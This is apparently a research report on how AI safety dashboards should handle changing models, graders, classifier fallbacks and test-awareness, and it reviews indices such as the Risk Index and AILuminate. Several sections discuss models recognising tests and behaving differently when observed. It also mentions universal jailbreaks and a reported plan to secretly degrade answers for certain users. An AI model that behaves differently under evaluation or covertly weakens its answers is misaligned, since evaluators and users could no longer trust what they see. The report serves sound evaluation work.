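A dashboard that records only "refused" or "answered" has no category for a safe completion. Adding a label for unsafe answers helps, but still counts a vague hint the same as a working recipe. Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe answers on four levels of severity, from negligible to high. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

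With a scale, graders must place three boundaries instead of one, and anyone who wants a single average must decide how many low-severity answers are as bad as one high-severity answer. Publishing the share of responses at each level is usually better, because readers can work out an old-style refusal rate from the detailed labels, but not the reverse.

The labels also need a rule for mixed responses. In its reply to the fireworks question, GPT-5 apologises, declines to give figures, points to the relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist. A program that searches for refusal phrases would label this a refusal, but a person reading the whole reply might label it partial help. A separate label, "refusal with useful alternatives", could cover such cases.

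### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8, and many flagged requests about biology, and some about AI development, go to Claude Opus 5. No model answers flagged attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers who use the API have to turn it on.

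Suppose the classifiers stop 80 of 100 hacking prompts, and Fable itself refuses 5 of the remaining 20. With switching off, the refusal rate is 85%. With switching on, Opus receives the 80 blocked prompts. If it refuses 30 of them, the rate is 35%, even though Fable and its classifiers behave the same in both cases.

The operator should grade what Opus wrote in the 50 extra answers to find out whether they could do harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That may be true of the most dangerous tasks, but a weaker model can still give a harmful answer to an easier one.

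These refusals are easy to record wrongly. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows that a request blocked before any output returns a normal response with no text and a field marked "refusal". A program that detects refusals by looking for phrases such as apologies would find none and might count the empty reply as an answer. On tests of dangerous skills, a refusal can instead be mistaken for inability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the institute's testing software, Inspect, warns that a blocked attempt typically scores zero, as a real failure would, so the model looks incapable even though a filter blocked the attempt.

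In longer conversations, once a request has switched to Opus, the API may send later turns straight there for about an hour without marking a new switch, so the operator needs to record which model answered each turn. Inspect also ignores the switching option, with a warning, when it reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The same test script could therefore report 35% through Anthropic and 85% through one of those companies.

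The filter can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If Fable had previously handed 40% of a dashboard's harmless biology prompts to another model, the same reduction would bring that down to about 6%. On the API with switching off, this would look like a large improvement in over-refusal, and a reader would probably credit the model rather than the filter.

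### Testing the model or the product

An engine on a test bench and a car on a racetrack both produce valid measurements, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine improved. Zhu and colleagues use this comparison to argue that evaluators must first decide what they are testing. With Fable there are at least three possibilities:

| What the operator tests | What the result describes |
|---|---|
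| The model without classifiers | The effect of training |
| The API with switching off | Fable and its classifiers |
| The app, or the API with switching on | Fable, its classifiers and Opus |

Most users encounter the third, so a dashboard that tracks public exposure to harm should test it. A regulator asking whether training has made models safer needs the first, which outsiders can't access because the classifiers check every request to Fable. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers can use it.

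Published scores already mix these levels. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in a configuration that fell back to Opus 4.8, so the score measures the two models together. For a safety indicator, the operator can at least use the log to separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both share one "refusal" field, but a second field names the classifier responsible.

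None of these labels would capture an answer that a developer had subtly made worse. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a plan, disclosed in Fable 5's launch documents, to do this for prompts that seemed aimed at building rival AI models. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic's help page now lists such requests among those that visibly switch to Opus. A deliberately weakened answer is neither a refusal nor obviously partial help, and an outsider could detect it only by comparing its quality with that of an unrestricted answer.

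### When people become harder to please

The best evidence on whether human judgement is a steadier standard than a program comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can prefer either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

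Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share was 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 points a month, but voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month.

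A simple model explains how both can happen. Suppose a voter thinks one answer is worth 6 out of 10 and the other 5, and accepts anything above 5.5, so they choose the first. If their threshold later rises to 6.5, the voter will vote "both are bad" on the same two answers, even though they still prefer the first.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations. The rise was 1.63 points a month after they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 on easy English prompts. It also appeared in periods when the website didn't change. When they compared the same voter on the same pair at least a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes. The log identifies voters by network address, so a "voter" may be a household or an office. Voters who arrived later also cast harsher first votes. The researchers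 can't tell whether voters raised their standards or noticed more faults, but either would change the meaning of the label.

The drift can hide progress as well as create an apparent decline. Models on Arena improved so much that by August 2024 a typical one would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%.

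Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift because all the models shared it. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted them. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. In round numbers, if "both are bad" votes rise by 14 points in ten months on one model's pairs and by 12 on other unchanged pairs, only 2 points remain after the correction. Three of the 18 models still had a significant upward trend afterwards, and one a downward trend.

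These votes show that the drift in an absolute label can be larger than most safety trends. But they are about quality in general and end in August 2024, so they don't show that people who judge harmful content have become stricter, or that Arena's voters have kept getting stricter since then. Comparative labels are steadier, but the ranking won't change if every model becomes more dangerous at the same rate.

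A dashboard could use a stricter anchor than Arena had, because it can store exact prompts and answers. If human graders regularly see some old answers mixed in with new ones, without dates, any change in how they label the old ones must come from the graders. But if society comes to regard a kind of answer as harmful, a current measure should reflect that, so Chen and colleagues suggest reporting results by both the fixed standard and the current one.

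### Replacing a model grader

Most dashboards use AI models as graders, and providers retire those too. A new grader is not reliably stricter or better than the one it replaces. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared graders from two model families on the same responses. Accuracy clearly improved in only 2 of 18 steps from one grader to the next, and in none of the nine steps between successive MiniMax releases.

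Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score 348 machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on specially built test items, but the difference on ordinary proposals was small and could have been due to chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of ordinary proposals the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between them. However, it still wrote a specific critique of each one and counted more defects in the flawed ones. This is another reason to store separate labels as well as an overall score.

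They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

| What happened | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The scale moved | The average shifts but the order holds | Correct the old scores |
| The order changed | Many items swap places | Regrade everything |
| The scale collapsed | Most items get the same score | Reject the new grader |

Safety graders also disagree, although a yes-or-no question about harm may be easier to grade consistently than the scientific merit of a research proposal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic graders with human labels on responses from two models under an automated attack called GCG. People judged similar shares of responses harmful for Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). A classifier from the HarmBench safety test gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation filter gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Switching a dashboard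 from one of these graders to the other could reverse which model appears safer.

The errors were concentrated in particular subjects. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful responses from Llama-3, and 14 of those were misinformation such as fake news. The moderation filter wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 responses, 32 of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. One average correction for the whole test would be wrong for both misinformation and weapons.

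Graders can also refuse to grade. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that its main grader declined 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly where an attack had succeeded. Counting the declined responses as safe would have lowered the measured success of attacks by 7 to 9 points for each defence. A new grader with stricter safeguards may decline more of the worst answers, which would make the models seem to have improved.

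Taking several votes from one grader doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from the same model tended to contain the same mistakes. On one test, taking five votes from their smallest grader raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### A bridging study for graders

To bridge two graders, the operator runs both on the same stored answers before the old one becomes unavailable. The sample should include every kind of harm, every developer and plenty of answers that the old grader marked as harmful, since a random sample may contain few of these. People should also label some of the answers, especially those on which the graders disagree. Without these labels, the study can show how the graders differ but not which is more accurate.

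With yes-or-no labels, two numbers describe the change. Let *a* be the share of the old grader's harmful labels that the new one confirms, and *b* the share of its harmless labels that the new one overturns. A harmful-answer rate of *h* under the old grader then becomes

$$h_{\text{new}}=a\,h_{\text{old}}+b\,(1-h_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.05. An old rate of 10% becomes 13.5%, but an old rate of 30% becomes only 30.5%. Adding 3.5 points to every old figure would therefore overstate the rates for the less safe models.

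The operator should make the calculation separately for each category:

| Category | Old grader | New grader | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 12% | 8% | −4 |
| Hacking | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Misinformation | 8% | 20% | +12 |
| **Average** | **10%** | **13%** | **+3** |

If the new grader gives an average of 15% in the next period, the published rate appears to rise by 5 points, but 3 of those come from the change of grader and only 2 from the models. If misinformation made up 60% of the prompts and the other two categories 20% each, switching graders would add 6.6 points instead of 3. The effect can also differ between models. Switching from phrase matching to whole-response grading lowered GPT-5 mini's refusal rate and raised Claude Opus 5's.

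Such estimates need a fair number of answers. If the new grader adds 30 harmful labels in a sample of 400 and removes 14, the shift is +4 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. In a category with only 100 answers and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be about 3.3 points. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 gradings, enough to catch a collapse like Mistral's but too few for a precise correction in each category.

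An operator who has stored every response can avoid most of this by regrading the whole archive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* explains why this works even with an imperfect grader. A constant bias affects earlier and later results equally, so it cancels in the comparison, unless the models have changed in a way the grader can't detect. There is also some evidence that newer graders can judge older responses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that graders trained on stronger models' answers judged weaker models' answers about as well as graders trained on the weaker models' answers did.

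The operator can regrade only the responses it stored. If old responses are missing and the bridge shows a large change in the models' order, or shifts that differ widely between models, the operator should end the series and start a new one. The same applies if the definition of harm has changed and nobody can apply the new definition to the old data. The grader's instructions count as part of the grader. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change in scoring policy by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever it is unsure, which changes the results while the grader's name stays the same.

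### Newer models recognise more tests

A model that knows it is in a test may behave differently from one that thinks it has a real user. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

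Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. OpenAI's models went from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but the first was a small Haiku model and the last a large Opus, so size may explain part of the increase. The measurement is also biased by which model wrote the real transcripts, which accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings and can change the ranking. The upward pattern within families is suggestive, but it rests on two or three models in each.

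Being able to recognise a test when asked is also different from noticing one unprompted. Some models say in their written reasoning that they think they are being tested, which is direct evidence of unprompted noticing. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The figures for the two models come from different tests, so they don't show a fall. They are also lower bounds on how often models notice a test, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

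The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often in tests designed to tempt it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), other experiments of this kind found effects that differed in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study in which such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did.

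The possible bias in a trend is easy to calculate. If a model refuses a share *u* of harmful prompts that it takes for real requests and *v* of those that it recognises as tests, and it recognises a share *q*, then

$$R=u+q\,(v-u)$$

Suppose *u* is 70% and *v* is 90%. If one model recognises 20% of prompts as tests and the next recognises 60%, the measured refusal rate rises from 74% to 82%, though people making real requests are refused as often as before. If models behave worse in tests because they assume nothing is at stake, the same rise in recognition lowers the indicator. If recognition stayed constant, it would distort the indicator's level but not its trend.

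Keeping the prompts fixed doesn't prevent this, and may make it worse once the prompts appear in training data. The effect is probably smaller for blunt requests than for elaborate scenarios in which an agent could misbehave unseen, because a model has reason to refuse a blunt request no matter who sends it.

### Which checks help?

An operator can ask each new model whether the dashboard's prompts look like tests, and publish the result beside the safety score, as Li and colleagues recommend. This is cheap and works through an API, but the question may prompt suspicion, and a model could answer dishonestly. Reading the model's reasoning avoids prompting suspicion, but misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. If both measures stay flat across models, a change in test recognition is less likely to explain the trend in safety scores.

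Comparing prompts within the test is more informative. If refusals rise only on the most test-like prompts, a plausible cause is that the models recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* used this check on models deliberately trained on harmful advice, and found that responses to the most test-like questions shifted at least as much as responses to the others. The author still couldn't rule out recognition, because all the questions were recognisably test-like.

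In the same study, one model's answers looked normal even after training in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful, but with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, its answers got worse as the harmful share grew. A test run only with reasoning on would have missed this change. Operators can run each model both ways where the provider allows it.

Making tests more realistic should help but is hard to do well. One method takes real conversations and replaces the last few replies with the tested model's own. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected the ratings after replacing up to nine messages. Suppressing the model's internal recognition that it is being tested is a more direct check, but it requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use it on commercial models.

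The most important comparison is between test results and behaviour in real traffic. The provider could make it, but an outside operator would have to trust the provider's figures. Until outsiders can make the comparison themselves, the safest course is to narrow the claim. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that limits claims in this way. An operator would report that a model refused 82% of a stated set of test prompts, but would not present 82% as its refusal rate in ordinary use. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the test.

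## How do existing safety dashboards and indices handle these changes?

Six published series show how operators deal with these problems, and four of them test models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced the Risk Index, an average of six safety tests, in late 2025. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat systems from Poor to Excellent by how often they give harmful responses. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) ranks models on existing safety tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains trend lines from the British government's own testing.

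The other two series mostly assess companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much developers disclose about their models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded companies in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for extreme risks.

A company's conduct and its models' behaviour can easily move in opposite directions. A developer might publish a better whistleblowing policy in the same month as a model that answers more harmful requests, so a rise in its conduct grade is no evidence that its models have become safer. Conduct is easier to follow over time, though, because companies last longer than models. (The AI Safety Index mixes the two a little. Four of its 37 indicators are results from model tests, including the Center for AI Safety's and HELM Safety, so a revision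 to those tests can affect company grades.)

### Who is in the series

The Future of Life Institute has the clearest written rule for choosing companies. It selects those with the most capable models and includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. For the summer 2026 edition, it kept all eight companies from the previous one, including DeepSeek, which had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection. It also added Mistral, which came last with 0.33 points on a scale where an A is worth 4.

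Adding Mistral alone would have lowered a plain average over the companies from 1.39 to 1.27. The institute's summary avoids this by showing each company's grade beside its previous one, with no trend for Mistral. Readers can follow this matched comparison without any statistics.

Many of the UK AI Security Institute's charts instead show the best result that any system has achieved so far, so a new system changes the line only if it beats the record, and retiring a system never lowers it. This works well for dangerous capabilities, because once an available system can carry out a difficult cyberattack, the danger remains even if the next system is worse at it. But the line can never fall, and it can rise by chance as the institute tests more systems.

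The same kind of line would be misleading for safeguards. Suppose experts need 2, 7, 1 and 3 hours to break the safeguards of four successive systems. The best-so-far line would be 2, 7, 7, 7, even though an attacker could now choose the third system, which takes only an hour to break.

For its main safeguard comparison, the UK AI Security Institute instead used two leading systems released six months apart. It looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, but two systems can't establish a trend. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and it warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured. More capable systems weren't reliably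 harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

### Did AI companies become less transparent?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best test of how far a published trend can survive changes in its construction. It awards a point for each of 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses how much energy it used to train a model. The average score rose sharply and then fell:

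| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 kept, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who compiled the information | Researchers | Companies | 7 companies, researchers for the other 6 |
| **Average score** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues began the second edition six months after the first and kept all 100 indicators, but they asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to this change, because companies used the reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Disclosure did increase, since anyone could now read this information, but the companies might not have become more open if nobody had asked.

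Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats the later fall as evidence that AI companies "grew less transparent". A large part of the fall, though, comes from the change in companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the scores of the four companies that were new that year: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The exact average for all 13 companies was 40.69, which makes a total of 529 points. Without the newcomers' 86 points, the other nine companies average

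(529 − 86) / 9 = 49.2

The newcomers therefore lowered the average by about 8.5 points, roughly half of the 17-point fall. The rest came from changes in the nine continuing companies' scores and the departure of five companies that were in the 2024 edition.

Seven of the nine companies scored lower than in 2024. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while the other four each fell by fewer than 10. Writer and IBM scored higher, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history.

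Even these matched changes don't compare scores on identical criteria, because the researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that repeated its 2024 disclosures word for word could therefore have lost points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria, but still presents the lower scores as a decline in transparency.

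The way researchers gathered the information also affected the scores. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers compiled both companies' reports in 2025. Companies that took part more actively tended to score higher. Letting companies respond to their first scores in 2025 added an average of 9.71 points, more than half the size of the fall people were trying to explain.

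There is some better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 of 19 (74%) in 2024 to 7 of 23 (30%) in 2025. The 2025 list was longer and may have included companies less willing to report, but two of the nine continuing companies also stopped submitting reports.

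The order of the companies is also somewhat more reliable than the average, because it wouldn't change if the new indicators were harder for every company by the same amount. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but in 2025 OpenAI ranked fifth and Meta sixth. The new indicators also cover different subjects, which could explain some of the reversal.

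So only a weaker version of the AI Index's reading holds. Several large developers probably did become less open, but the 17-point fall doesn't measure by how much. A cleaner estimate could start with the nine companies and nine indicators that stayed the same, which give 81 direct comparisons. Researchers could also score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, though the old reports would lack information that nobody had requested at the time.

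Readers can work out much of this because Wan and colleagues describe the changes in unusual detail, including how the old indicators relate to the new ones. The scoring also seems consistent. In 2025, two researchers independently scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them, slightly more than in earlier editions.

### Changing or keeping the questions

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index changed much less between its last two editions. It kept 35 indicators and added two to the Current Harms domain, one on how companies handle major safety incidents and one on military uses of AI. That domain had seven indicators in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

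If every indicator in the domain had equal weight, the domain score of a company with a C (2.0) on the seven old indicators and an F (0) on both new ones would fall to 1.56. Current Harms is one of six domains, so the company's overall score would fall by only about 0.07, though that could be enough to change a letter grade. The real effect is impossible to calculate because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator.

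HELM Safety gives every model the same prompts. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* describes a version with 400 harmful requests and results for 81 models. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* covers another 100 prompts from the same leaderboard. Outsiders can see responses to individual prompts in both sets, so they can use the methods described earlier to look for leaked or unreliable prompts. But Stanford AIMS marks both sets as saturated.

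An operator also can't extend one of these series with results from another source just because the test has the same name. HELM Safety puts each HarmBench request to the model directly, while the original HarmBench evaluation wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different grader. Switching from one to the other would change both the difficulty of the test and how responses are labelled.

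AILuminate has stronger protection against leaks. For each language, MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts and keeps another 12,000 private for official tests, so a model trained on the practice prompts is still tested on unfamiliar ones. But outsiders can't inspect the private prompts for changes in difficulty.

### What the scores give weight to

The Risk Index is simple to calculate. It is the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100, where lower means safer:

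| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Usefulness on biology questions that could aid misuse |
| Agent Red Teaming | Vulnerability to jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on hard academic questions |
| MASK | Giving deliberately false answers under pressure |
| MACHIAVELLI | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentional harm in text adventure games |

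The Center for AI Safety runs the tests itself, so differences between models don't come from developers testing their own models in different ways. A model's score also doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, so scores are better than ranks to follow over time. At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. If a model safer than Gemini 3 Pro were added, Gemini's rank would drop but its score would stay the same.

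Because the Risk Index weights its six scores equally, a fall in one can cancel out a rise in another. If a model's overconfidence score falls by 18 points and its virology score rises by 18, its Risk Index doesn't change, although most people worried about biological weapons would say the model had become more dangerous. The operator of an index has to choose some weights, but readers of this one know what they are and can recalculate the average with different weights if they have the six scores.

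The AI Safety Index gives its reviewers more freedom. They assign a letter grade for each domain, and the Future of Life Institute averages the grades first across reviewers and then across domains. Reviewers can give less weight to a weak indicator, but their priorities can also change between editions without any change in the published method. The grading scale describes absolute standards, which should help keep grades consistent, though the Arena votes showed that people can become harder to please even when the answers they judge stay the same. In summer 2026, only one of the seven reviewers was new.

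Letter grades can also make a small change look bigger than it is. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its new score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B− instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 0.023, enough to keep its C+. The institute also publishes the scores to two decimal places, and these are a better basis for a trend.

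### A grade that moves with its reference

AILuminate grades most systems by comparing them with a reference that MLCommons made from two open models. A system is Very Good if it gives less than half as many harmful responses as the reference, Good if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many, Fair above 1.5 times, and Poor above 3 times. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit. A system earns it by giving harmful responses to fewer than 0.1% of prompts.

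Suppose a system responds harmfully to 1.2% of the prompts and never changes, while MLCommons updates the reference to safer models:

| Reference rate | System's rate divided by reference rate | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 1.5% | 0.8 | Good |
| 0.6% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 0.3% | 4.0 | Poor |

The same responses earn four different grades. This is reasonable for a buyer choosing between today's products, because a system that was impressive two years ago may now be worse than a free alternative. As a safety trend it would be badly misleading, because a user of the system faces the same risk in all four rows. Conversely, if the reference and every system on the market halved their harmful responses, most grades would stay the same despite a large improvement in safety.

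If the reference became safe enough, no system could be graded Very Good. The Very Good limit is half the reference rate, so once that rate fell to 0.2%, the limit would be 0.1% and every system below it would already qualify as Excellent.

If MLCommons keeps the reference fixed, however, the reference can serve as an anchor linking two prompt sets. Suppose new prompts are twice as hard, and the system's rate rises from 1.2% to 2.4% while the reference's rises from 1.5% to 3.0%. The ratio is still 0.8, so the grade is still Good. Because the reference consists of open models, MLCommons can keep copies and run them on each new set of prompts. The ratio corrects for harder prompts only if they raise both rates in the same proportion, and the correction doesn't apply to the fixed 0.1% limit.

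The grade limits have also changed. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model* describes a trial version in which the worst grade began at four times the rate of the best accessible models. A system at 3.5 times the comparison rate would have received the second-worst grade in that version but receives the worst in the current one. A chart of letter grades across the two versions could therefore show a decline caused entirely by the new limits.

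### When a result is missing

Stanford CRFM avoided missing results on HELM Safety by fully evaluating every model in the table. At launch, it said that developers' own reports often left out a test or gave results only for an earlier version of the model. Running the evaluations takes more work than collecting published scores, but no model benefits from its developer having skipped a difficult test.

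The announcement of the Risk Index gives no rule for a model that lacks one of the six scores. If the operator averaged only the available scores, a model could look safer or more dangerous depending on which test it had missed. For example, a model that scores 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 averages 35, but it would get 30 if the last score were missing and 40 if the first were. Gaps are less likely than in an index that depends on other people's results, because the Center for AI Safety runs its own tests, but a provider could still retire a model before the center adds a new test.

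Missing information means something different in an index of conduct. The Transparency Index rightly gives no point when a company discloses nothing, because it measures disclosure. It makes a sensible exception for information the company doesn't have. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, so it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that would know.

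The Future of Life Institute has a harder task because it tries to assess companies' practices as well as their openness. It sends every company a survey, but only five of the nine replied in 2026. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition, and its overall grade fell from D to F. Some of that fall could reflect missing evidence rather than worse practices. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work.

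Mistral, which didn't reply either, makes a related complaint in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It objects that the index penalises open-weight developers, because the businesses that use its models can add their own safety controls. An index of developers will miss those controls. But users can also remove safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply strip the refusal training from an open-weight model. Mistral also had one of the three lowest scores on the Transparency Index, even though developers of open-weight models scored higher than others on average.

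### Are old editions recalculated?

The UK AI Security Institute began testing in November 2023, but its trends report covers models released since 2022, so it must have tested the earliest ones after their release. Price collectors can't go back and re-measure in this way. New results can also change the estimated trend without changing the old observations. The report gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In a later post, the institute wrote that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. Outsiders can't fully check the calculation because the institute keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret and publishes mostly aggregated results.

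The Transparency Index's published comparisons show the 2025 scores beside the original 2024 ones. The AI Safety Index also shows old grades beside new ones, but this is less of a problem because 35 of the 37 indicators are in common.

The Center for AI Safety will need to recalculate the Risk Index whenever it changes one of the tests. Suppose it replaces a test on which models average 20 with a harder one on which they average 50. The average Risk Index would rise by 5 points, which would look like a loss of safety. The center could prevent this by running the new test on the old models and recalculating their averages, as long as it still had access to those models.

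According to Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, Artificial Analysis re-scores all earlier models whenever it revises its Intelligence Index, which measures capability as a weighted average of ten tests.

| Series | What it measures | Who is in it | Questions | Scoring | Missing and old results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Index | Model behaviour | Leading models | Six tests at launch | Plain average | No rule in the launch announcement |
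| AILuminate | Model behaviour | Chat systems | Public and private prompts | Grade relative to a reference | Old grades depend on the reference and scale used |
| HELM Safety | Model behaviour | 81 models | Same prompts for all, some saturated | Score on each test | Full evaluation of every model |
| UK AI Security Institute trends | Capabilities and safeguards | More than 30 systems | The institute's own tests, partly secret | Mostly best result so far | Some older models tested after release |
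| Transparency Index | Company disclosure | 13 companies, 9 from 2024 | 9 of 100 indicators unchanged | One point per indicator | Non-disclosure earns no point; 2024 scores kept |
| AI Safety Index | Mostly company conduct | 9 companies, 8 from the last edition | 35 of 37 indicators kept | Expert grades without fixed weights | Public evidence if no survey reply; last grade shown |

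## How should a dashboard be revised, and what should it publish?

When an operator estimates all the periods together, old figures change whenever new results arrive. In the earlier example of chain drift, where model B missed period 3, the time-product-dummy estimate for that period was 7.5 points at first and fell to 5 once the period 4 results were added. By then the operator had presumably published the 7.5, and somebody may have acted on it.

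The operator can replace the 7.5 with 5, or leave it alone and find a way to attach period 4 to a series that the latest estimates no longer support. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, calls this the extension problem and says research on it continues. He also shows that forbidding any revision can distort later figures. A statistician who starts with a single year of data can weight goods only by that year's prices, and must keep those weights if the past figures and the formula both have to stay fixed. In his US data, consumption doubled between 2000 and 2025 when valued at 2000 prices, but rose by only 82% when valued at the average prices of the whole period.

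### One index that stays fixed and one that changes

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes both kinds of series. It treats its ordinary consumer price index as final once published. The Bureau's *Handbook of Methods* explains that pensions, tax brackets and private contracts depend on the index, so revisions would be costly for the people who use it. The Bureau can do this because its own staff collect nearly all the prices on time.

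The chained index also accounts for shoppers switching between goods, so it needs current spending data, which arrive months later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore publishes a preliminary figure, revises it in three quarterly steps and makes it final 10 to 12 months after first publication. The Bureau says that moving from annual to quarterly revisions in 2015 cut the wait for a final figure by an average of 11 months.

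The Congressional Research Service's *The Chained Consumer Price Index* notes that, because the chained index is revised, a government using it to raise benefits would have to wait for the final number or pay people based on an estimate that might change. A 2017 law nevertheless ties federal income tax brackets to the chained index, so a revised index can still be used for such purposes if everyone knows in advance which release counts.

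A fixed series suits a safety dashboard that triggers automatic action, such as an inspection when the indicator falls by 5 points. Most dashboards don't do this, and for them a revised series is probably better because readers mostly want the best current estimate of the trend. The operator can easily print the first-published figures beside the revised ones.

Correcting a mistake is different from routine revision. The Bureau corrects its fixed index only when the published 12-month change lies outside the 90% confidence interval around the corrected change, and leaves smaller errors in place. An operator whose figures aren't used to set pensions can correct every error it finds, as long as it marks the change.

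### Fitting a new period onto an old series

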